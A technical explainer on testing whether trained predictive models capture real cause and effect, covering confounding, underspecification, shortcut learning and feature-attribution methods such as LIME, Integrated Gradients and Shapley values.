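# Checking whether a data-driven model has learned real cause and effect: attribution, sensitivity and causal-inference methods

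## What would it mean for a trained model to have learned cause and effect?

A data-driven model learns the relation between its inputs and outputs from data rather than from known laws. Examples include a weather model trained on decades of past weather, a hydrological model that predicts river flow from rainfall records, and a hospital score that estimates a patient's risk of complications. Such models can predict very well while relying on relations that would fail if someone acted on them or if conditions changed. Researchers look for this fault with three families of tools: feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to a prediction; sensitivity tests, which change an input and measure how much the output changes; and causal inference, which estimates effects, and sometimes the whole pattern of causes, from data.

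Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that scientists can extract causal mechanisms from trained models by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning. They also warn that an explanation can be illusory and itself needs testing. What to test for depends on what it means for a model to have learned cause and effect. This can mean three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

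### Fitting a model to data

The inputs of a model are its features, and the quantity it predicts is the target. To fit a model, a developer chooses a family of functions and runs a search for the member f whose predictions have the smallest average error on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity that the search tries to minimise as

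R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X stands for the features, Y for the target, ℓ for a penalty such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and E for the average over the distribution that produced the training data. The developer then measures the same error on held-out records, a random share of the data that the search did not use.

Nothing in this formula refers to causes. In a linear model with a single feature, where feature X and target Y are both measured from their averages, the slope that minimises squared error is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the feature. It differs from zero whenever X and Y vary together, whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable drives both. With many features, a feature gets weight if it lowers the error that the others leave, whether or not it causes the target. Minimising error therefore doesn't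 distinguish a causal relationship from any other correlation that holds throughout the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that deep networks trained in this way tend to use such correlations, including those with the background of an image or the presence of certain words.

### Observing a value and setting it

Causal claims are about what happens under an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside. The usual notation, do(X = x), distinguishes this from observing that X has the value x.

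A structural causal model makes the difference precise. It has an equation for each variable, written in terms of the variable's direct causes and a noise term for everything left out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with equations such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter and Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on. A cook could intervene on the flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. In the model, this replaces the equation for Flame with a fixed value, which removes the arrows into Flame, and leaves every other equation alone. The intervention can still affect whether the meat cooks, because that equation contains Flame, but it doesn't change the gas level.

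A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It makes them correlate even if neither affects the other, and if nobody has measured it, an analyst can easily mistake the correlation for a direct effect. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example, with a machine-checked proof. A variable U equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and X and Y both copy U. Observing X = 1 therefore makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 doesn't change U, so the probability that Y = 1 is still p.

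### The barometer forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the same gap with air pressure, a barometer and a storm. Some simple numbers turn the illustration into a forecasting problem. Let C be a drop in air pressure, in units that give it an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The drop drives the wind Y, and a barometer registers the drop with some error:

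Y = 2C + N

P = C + E

Here P is the position of the needle, and Y is the wind's departure from its average. E is the instrument's error, and N covers all other influences on the wind. Both have average 0, with variance 1 for E and s² for N, and C, E and N are mutually independent. The causal graph is P ← C → Y. The pressure drop confounds the needle and the wind, and no arrow runs from the needle to the wind.

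A developer who has only the needle readings regresses Y on P. The covariance of P and Y is 2 and the variance of P is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1 and the fitted model is Ŷ = P. Its mean squared error is 2 + s², compared with 4 + s² for always predicting the average wind. No other linear forecast that uses P alone has a lower error.

Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle up by one unit. The model's output rises by 1, but the wind does not change. In symbols, the best linear prediction of Y after observing P = p is p, while E[Y | do(P = p)] = 0 for every p. The push counts as an intervention only if it is independent of the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an experimenter who first looks at the pressure and then sets the needle to match would preserve the correlation between needle and storm, even though the needle does not cause the storm.

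The forecast can also fail when no one moves the needle. If the weather station replaces its barometer with a less accurate one whose error has variance 3, the old rule Ŷ = P has a mean squared error of 4 + s², the same as always predicting the average. A rule based on the pressure drop itself, Ŷ = 2C, would keep its mean squared error of s² whatever happened to the barometer.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. By that definition, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on how it is used. Predicting the wind from the barometer needle is sound practice for a forecaster who keeps the same instrument, but it is a shortcut at the station with the poorer barometer, and for anyone who wants to calm the wind by moving the needle.

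### Three claims about one feature

Dependence is a property of the model alone. A model depends on a feature if changing the feature changes the output. The model Ŷ = P depends on the needle, and a person who knows no meteorology can verify this by trying different inputs.

A feature causes an outcome if intervening on the feature would change the outcome. Whether it does depends only on the world. Moving the needle would not change the outcome, whether or not anyone had trained a model.

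Matching response compares the two. It holds if a change in the feature moves the model's output by as much as it would move the outcome. For a feature X that goes from x to x + δ while the other features R stay at r, the requirement is

f(x + δ, r) − f(x, r) = E[Y | do(X = x + δ, R = r)] − E[Y | do(X = x, R = r)].

The left side depends only on the model, and the right side depends only on the world. For the needle, the left side is δ and the right side is 0.

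Four cases from the barometer example show that the three claims can hold or fail in several combinations. In all but the first, the model has both C and P as inputs. With the original barometer, fitting this model gives Ŷ = 2C, with no weight on the needle. The last case assumes a barometer without error, so P equals C in every record and Ŷ = C + P fits as well as Ŷ = 2C.

| Model | Input raised by one unit | Change in output | Change in wind | Claims that hold |
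|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = P | P | 1 | 0 | dependence |
| Ŷ = 2C | C | 2 | 2 | dependence, matching response, causation |
| Ŷ = 2C | P | 0 | 0 | matching response |
| Ŷ = C + P | C, with P held fixed | 1 | 2 | dependence, causation |

In the last row, the model uses a genuine cause but gets the size of its effect wrong when P is held fixed. If the pressure drop could move the needle as it normally does, both inputs would rise by one unit, the output would rise by 2, and the response would match. A claim that a model responds correctly must therefore specify what happens to the other inputs.

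A feature can also affect the outcome without the model depending on it. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, use five small causal graphs to separate a feature's usefulness for prediction from its effect on the outcome. In one graph, X₁ affects Y only through X₂, so a model that has both features can ignore X₁ without predicting any worse. When they fitted a standard tree-based model, X₁ got a low importance score, although manipulating it would have a large effect on Y. In another graph, the feature is a consequence of the outcome, and it predicts Y well even though changing it would not change Y.

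Much of the confusion arises because a model's dependence on an input is itself a causal relation, but one inside the computer. Pushing the needle really does cause the forecast to change. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on explainable AI, distinguishes the structural causal model of the trained network, whose variables are its layers and outputs, from that of the world it makes predictions about. "The needle caused the prediction of high wind" is true of the network, but it is easily misread as the false claim that the needle caused the high wind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, call this conflation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains. How much it matters in practice depends on the use, since a forecaster may need only accurate predictions, while a planner who will act on a feature needs the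 model to respond to changes in it as the world would.

### What a test score leaves open

D'Amour and colleagues describe a good score on held-out data as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution. Matching response, however, is about cases where someone moves the barometer needle without changing the air pressure, and ordinary weather records contain no such cases.

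More data would not solve this problem, as the barometer example shows. Suppose that C, E and N all follow normal distributions, and imagine a second world in which the needle does drive the wind. In that world, P has variance 2, and Y = P + N′, where N′ is independent of P and has variance 2 + s². The joint distribution of P and Y is the same in both worlds, so the fitted model, Ŷ = P, and its test error are also the same. Yet the model's response to a push on the needle is exactly right in the second world and entirely wrong in the first. More records of needle and wind would give a more precise estimate of the test error, but would not make it possible to tell which world they came from. Methods that infer a causal graph from data face the same obstacle, and when they overcome it, they do so by adding assumptions.

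A different problem arises when several models fit the data equally well. With the error-free barometer, the rule Ŷ = (2 − w)C + wP makes the same predictions on every record whatever the value of w. But pushing the needle by one unit changes the output by w and does not change the wind. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance, much as a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. They looked for underspecification in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Even changing the random seed used to start training altered how the models did on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, while held-out performance stayed the same. Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal underspecification.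 It would not reveal the fault in the original forecast from P alone, because the data in that case determine the best linear model, and every retrained copy would have the same slope of 1.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and one on position. Testing the network on images with the same arrangement can't show which rule it learned. The network did well on such a test but fell to random guessing once the positions varied, which showed that it had been using position.

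Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general result of this kind for systems of on-off variables. When two causal models both fit the observations without error but disagree about the result of an intervention, no answer can agree with both. In the worst case, any method that learns from observations alone therefore has an error rate under intervention of at least half the disagreement rate between the two such models that disagree most often. This bound depends on the data only through which configurations of the variables have occurred, so more records do not lower it if the configurations that would distinguish the models never occur.

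The same researchers also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink varied with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with shape-based labels for 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagree with shape-based ones. The correlation in this task is artificial and unusually clean, so the figure doesn't indicate how often deployed models go wrong. But the result does show that a model with a perfect test score can still respond very wrongly when its input is changed.

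The variables that drive a system are often missing from the data, and a model has only their proxies, as the needle is a proxy for the pressure. *Position* (McCormick, 2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, uses the miasma theory of disease as a historical example. In the nineteenth century, foul air did predict outbreaks and sanitation often improved health, so the everyday evidence fitted both the theory that bad air caused disease and the theory that germs did. McCormick argues that more evidence of the same kind would not necessarily have settled the matter. Germ theory became compelling only when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes.

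## What does a feature-attribution score measure?

To check whether a model relies on a proxy, as the wind forecast relied on the barometer needle, we need to know which inputs its predictions depend on. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its share in a single prediction. In a linear model, the score is the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. With Ŷ = 2C, a pressure drop of 1 gets a score of 2. A neural network has no single coefficient for each input, so the scores have to be computed another way. The best-known methods are LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

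All of these methods compare the actual prediction with what the model would have produced without some of the features. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so each method replaces the missing feature with something, and the score depends on the replacement.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. For a text classifier, LIME repeatedly deletes random selections of words from the text, runs the classifier on each shortened version, and gives less weight to results from versions further from the original. It then fits a linear model with at most K words to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that model are the scores. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

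In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros showing which parts of x z keeps. D is a distance, σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complicated explanations.

The user chooses σ, K and the parts to switch off, and a poor choice can hide what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", a rule that no set of patches can express. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no linear imitation will be faithful, though the user can detect this by measuring how well g fits the samples. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to noise from the random sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) presents the sampling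 as one source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

The gradient of a model is the slope of its output with respect to each input. It can miss a feature entirely, although it seems a natural replacement for the coefficients of a linear model. For example, if a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, the slope at x = 2 is 0, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

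Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by adding up slopes along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

which is the average slope along the line times the distance that the feature travels. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the score is 1. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually suffice. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so a user can check the approximation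 by comparing the sum with that difference.

Completeness also implies that the scores depend on the baseline, because they divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. For Ŷ = 2C and a pressure drop of 1, the score is 2 with a baseline of 0 and −4 with a baseline of 3. A feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0 however heavily the model depends on it. If the baseline is a black image, for instance, black pixels always get a score of 0.

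Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero and which carries no signal of its own, such as a black image. The second condition matters because tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that image would include artefacts of its construction. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average record, random records from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. No baseline is correct for every purpose. A forecaster who wants to know why today's forecast differs from the seasonal average needs a different baseline from one who wants to know why it differs from yesterday's.

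### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In attribution the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Start with no features known, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much each one changes v when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. For n features this gives

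φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

The methods can give different scores for the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. If x₁ is changed from its baseline value first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ then gets credit for the whole rise. If x₂ is changed first, x₁ gets the credit. Shapley values average the two orders, so each feature scores 1/2. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, where x₁ is always the smaller of the two. The output therefore changes only with x₁, and the scores are 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.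 A LIME-style linear fit, with equal weight on all four combinations of present and absent features, gives each feature 1/2 and a constant of −1/4, so its output at the actual input is 3/4 instead of 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties. The scores and a constant must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must get 0. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its score must not fall. They also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values: a sample with k of n features present gets the weight

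(n − 1)/[C(n, k) k (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the fitted model to be exact at those two points. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting scores SHAP, and released software to compute them.

The uniqueness proof for Shapley values applies only after someone has decided what v(S) means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found so many ways to define it, with such different results, that it called the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness proofs. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original ones, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of axioms that single it out within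 a class of methods. Two methods can therefore disagree about min(x₁, x₂) even though each is the only one that satisfies some reasonable list of requirements.

A Shapley value is also easy to misread as advice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person scored by the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. The person might conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is the model's maximum output, so any change in x would lower it. The Shapley value measures how far the feature has moved the output from the average and doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in x.

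### Two ways to remove a feature

To compute v(S), the analyst must choose values for the features outside S. They can use a single baseline or average the output over many possible values, which can be done in two ways.

The conditional version averages over the other features as they occur together with the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The interventional version, also called marginal, averages over them independently of the known values:

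v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where R stands for the features outside S. With a table of records, the conditional version keeps only the rows that match the known values and averages the model's output over them. The interventional version keeps every row, overwrites the known features with the values in question, and then averages. The two always agree when the features are independent of each other.

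When features are correlated, the difference can be large. Suppose the model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and let both equal 1 in the record to explain. Given only that x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8, and the conditional calculation uses this value.

| Features known | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
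| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, x₁ adds 1 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ always adds 0, so their scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, which averages to 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, which averages to 0.4. The conditional version therefore gives x₂ 40% of the credit for the prediction, even though changing x₂ would not change the prediction.

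Shapley's axioms allow x₂ to receive a nonzero score even though f does not depend on it. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the axioms require a zero score only for a player that never contributes to v, and the conditional v does depend on x₂.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, yet the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data then made all ten scores identical. The noise made each feature value unique to one patient, so knowing any single feature identified the patient. The first feature added therefore received all the credit, and each feature is added first equally often. Counting near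 matches as matches avoids this problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

### The dispute over correlated features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, and that trying to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional averages more accurately makes it worse.

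They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the program. The numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others. Setting the inputs in S to chosen values and drawing the rest from their usual joint distribution therefore gives exactly the interventional average, even if we don't know how the real features affect each other. "Interventional" here refers to an intervention on the program, so the calculation does not describe what would happen to the wind or to a patient.

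Kumar and colleagues object that this procedure runs the model on inputs that could never occur. They describe a model with features X₁, X₂ and X₃, where X₃ is the product of the other two. Fixing X₁ and X₂ while drawing X₃ at random almost always produces a record in which X₃ is not their product. The training data contained no such records, so the model's output on them may have little to do with what it learned, but it still affects the score. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the more familiar example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence.

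They do not recommend the conditional version as a solution, because its scores depend on which features the analysis includes. If we add an exact copy of x₂ to the example above, their formulas give x₁ about 0.47, and x₂ and its copy about 0.27 each. The two features that the model does not use then have a higher combined score than the only one it uses. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

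How much impossible inputs matter depends on what the score is for. With the error-free barometer, every model of the form Ŷ = (2 − w)C + wP makes the same predictions on ordinary weather records. When C and P both equal 1, the conditional scores are 1 and 1 for all of these models, because each feature's value determines the other's. The interventional scores are 2 − w and w. They differ between the models only because the calculation uses records in which the needle disagrees with the pressure, which an error-free barometer never produces. These differences don't matter to someone who will only use the model on data from such a barometer, but they are essential to someone who wants to know what the model would do if the needle moved by itself. The objection to impossible inputs is stronger for the product X₃, because no intervention on the world could make a product differ from the product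 of its factors.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different question. Interventional scores are true to the model because they reflect the features it uses. Conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. This can be useful when a model isn't given a sensitive feature but could reconstruct it from others. For example, they fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people without using body mass index, and the conditional method still gave body mass index some of the credit.

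They support the argument with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. They then set up to ten features to their average values, in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. They also measured only the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show that any applicant would become more likely to repay.

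In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by interventional scores, and both did better than chance. But another linear model, which shares weight among correlated genes, did about as well with interventional scores. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Every cause in the simulation was one of the measured genes, so the results are weak evidence about cases like the needle, where crediting a correlated feature would be a mistake. For Ŷ = 2C with the original barometer and C = P = 1, the conditional method gives the needle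 a score of 0.5.

### Causal Shapley values

Both versions leave out how the features affect each other in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put this information in by defining

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the intervention now acts on the real features. If x₂ affects x₁, setting x₂ changes the distribution of x₁, and a model that uses only x₁ will respond. The method counts this as an indirect effect of x₂. If x₂ is merely correlated with x₁, setting it changes nothing else.

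The calculation therefore needs a causal graph as input. Heskes and colleagues worked through four graphs for a linear model that ignores one of its two features. For f = x₁ and the numbers used above, their formulas give these scores for x₁ and x₂:

| How the features are related | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
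| a third variable affects both | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| each affects the other | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Only the causal scores change with the graph. If x₂ causes x₁, the score of 0.4 that looked like an error is reasonable. Rozenfeld uses the same comparison to argue against the conditional version. If x₁ affects x₂ and causes must be added before their effects, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. If x₂ affects x₁ instead, they are 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional scores, 0.6 and 0.4. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method in effect assumes that each feature causes the other merely because they are correlated.

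A complete causal graph is rarely available in practice. Heskes and colleagues ask the user only for a rough causal order of groups of features and, for each group, a judgement on whether its members affect each other or share a hidden cause. They tested this on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., specifying that season affects weather. One day in October 2012 and one in December both had temperatures of about 13 °C and predictions of just over 6,000 rentals. The interventional scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions to temperature. The causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, reflecting the fact that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

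This calculation does not test the graph, so a wrong arrow produces wrong scores without warning. Causal Shapley values also divide up the model's output, not the real outcome. Suppose the forecast is Ŷ = P, the analysis includes the pressure drop C with the correct arrow from C to P, and C and P both equal 1. The causal scores are then 1/2 for the pressure drop and 1/2 for the needle. The needle still receives half the credit because the forecast responds to it, even though the wind does not.

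### Does explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi argues that the long disagreement over explanation methods has a single source, which is the belief among many researchers that no correct explanation exists to compare the methods with. According to Karimi, the correct explanation is the system's true structural causal model, which researchers have made too little effort to find.

The argument starts from six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. Two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a particular decision and how that decision would have differed with another input. Karimi then presents two theorems. The first is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second is that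 if someone's causal model differs from the true one, in even one equation or in the noise distribution, they will get at least one answer wrong.

Both theorems follow almost directly from their premises. Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches the true causal model's prediction, so the true model is sufficient almost by definition. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Every model other than the true one must then answer at least one question wrongly, which is what the theorem states.

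Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are tautological and replies that they describe an ideal. Statisticians likewise define the best possible classifier for a problem so that they have something to approximate, although they can rarely build it. This is a good reason to have an ideal, but it doesn't show that this ideal is the right one. The theorems can't show that either, because they assume that it is right.

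One ideal may not fit all six questions. The theorem on necessity requires exact answers to all of them at once, which is far more than most users need. In the barometer example, someone with the wrong value for s², the variance of the other influences on the wind, would fail Karimi's standard but could still say correctly that moving the needle leaves the wind unchanged.

Answering the questions about the model's workings does not require a causal model of the world, because a developer can set a trained model's inputs to any values and run it. The interventional scores of 1 and 0 for f = x₁ were computed this way, with no assumption about why x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Karimi's proof for these questions applies to someone who has only observational data on inputs and outputs, so confounding might mislead them.

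Knowing exactly how a model's inputs cause its output may not settle how much to attribute to each feature. We know what min(x₁, x₂) returns for every input, yet Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0 where the Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/2, because the two methods summarise the function's behaviour differently. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point with two valid but different explanations of a simple text model. One gives the average importance of each word over variations of the text, while the other gives a smallest set of words that is enough to produce the prediction for that text alone.

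Karimi's argument is strongest for claims about the world. LIME, Integrated Gradients and both the conditional and the interventional Shapley values use only the model and the data, so for the forecast Ŷ = P they give the needle the same score whether it drives the wind or only registers the pressure. We need causal knowledge from another source to decide whether that score reflects an influence on the wind. That knowledge need not be complete. Karimi recommends building partial causal models from known relationships, and accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for a user who only wants to detect patterns or anomalies.

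## Why can attribution scores mislead about what a model depends on?

Attribution scores can mislead even about a model's own workings, which can be studied without causal knowledge of the world. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, a feature had a positive score even though raising it would lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For a large class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values, the scores alone don't guarantee that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that a feature with a score of 0 has no effect. When a feature unrelated to the outcome still helps the model, its score can describe the model correctly and yet lead an expert to reject a sound model.

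### The impossibility theorem

The theorem describes how a model f behaves near one input x when only feature j changes, by at most δ in either direction. The user wants to know which of two patterns the output follows, such as whether it rises or falls as the feature increases. A loan applicant might ask this about income, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray changes the prediction at all.

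The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it did for Integrated Gradients, except that f(x′) becomes the average output over a baseline, which can be the training data or a single point:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Some models are a sum of separate functions of the features, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). A method is linear if, for every such model, it gives each feature j the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense because they can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, so the theorem does not cover them.

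The first assumption is that the baseline includes at least one training record whose value of feature j lies outside the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either pattern inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, satisfy the second assumption.

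Bilodeau and colleagues show that under these assumptions a model's behaviour near x does not limit the score. For any pattern inside the interval and any number φ, there is a model that follows the pattern and for which feature j has the score φ. Changing the model outside the interval changes the average output, and therefore the score, without changing the behaviour near x.

Attribution scores can mislead even when a model has only one feature. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − E[f(X)], whichever method computes it. If the baseline is the single value 0 and the input is x = 2, the score is f(2) − f(0).

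| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Score | If x rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 2 | 2 | output rises |
| f(x) = 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 0 | 2 | 2 | output falls |
| f(x) = 5 − 4x up to x = 1, then x | 5 | 2 | −3 | output rises |

Two of these models have the same score but opposite slopes at x = 2. Two others are identical for every x above 1, yet their scores have opposite signs. Adding more features does not fix these problems, because if the model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity give all the others a score of 0 and that feature keeps its score from the table.

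Now suppose a user looks at the scores and declares "the output falls" with some probability h, which can depend on the scores in any way. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of this declaration among all models whose output does fall. Specificity is the lowest probability of not making it among all models whose output rises. Because a rising and a falling model share the same scores, the user makes the declaration with the same probability h for both. Sensitivity is therefore at most h and specificity at most 1 − h, which gives

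sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets a sum of exactly 1, so no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to do better.

This is a worst-case result, so a rule might still work for most models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over simple models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square between 1/2 and 1. At x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models.

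### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested the methods on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalones, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, using different random seeds. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the feature's attribution score to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and the size of the score to predict whether the output would change by an unusually large amount.

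Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image results are less relevant to practice, because each test concerned a single pixel, while people who use attribution maps usually look at whole regions.

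The scores failed to predict direction partly because the test predicted a rise whenever a score was above a threshold. In a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below the baseline. If the baseline is the average, this happens in about half of all records. The sign of the score is then almost useless for predicting direction, even though dividing the score by the distance would give the weight exactly. With a baseline of minimum values, no feature is below the baseline, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with this baseline.

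People do use scores this way, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite fairness research that does so, and a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the score and the feature's distance from the baseline then determine the slope. It also does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Gradients depend only on the model's behaviour at x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, though they can still fail for larger ones.

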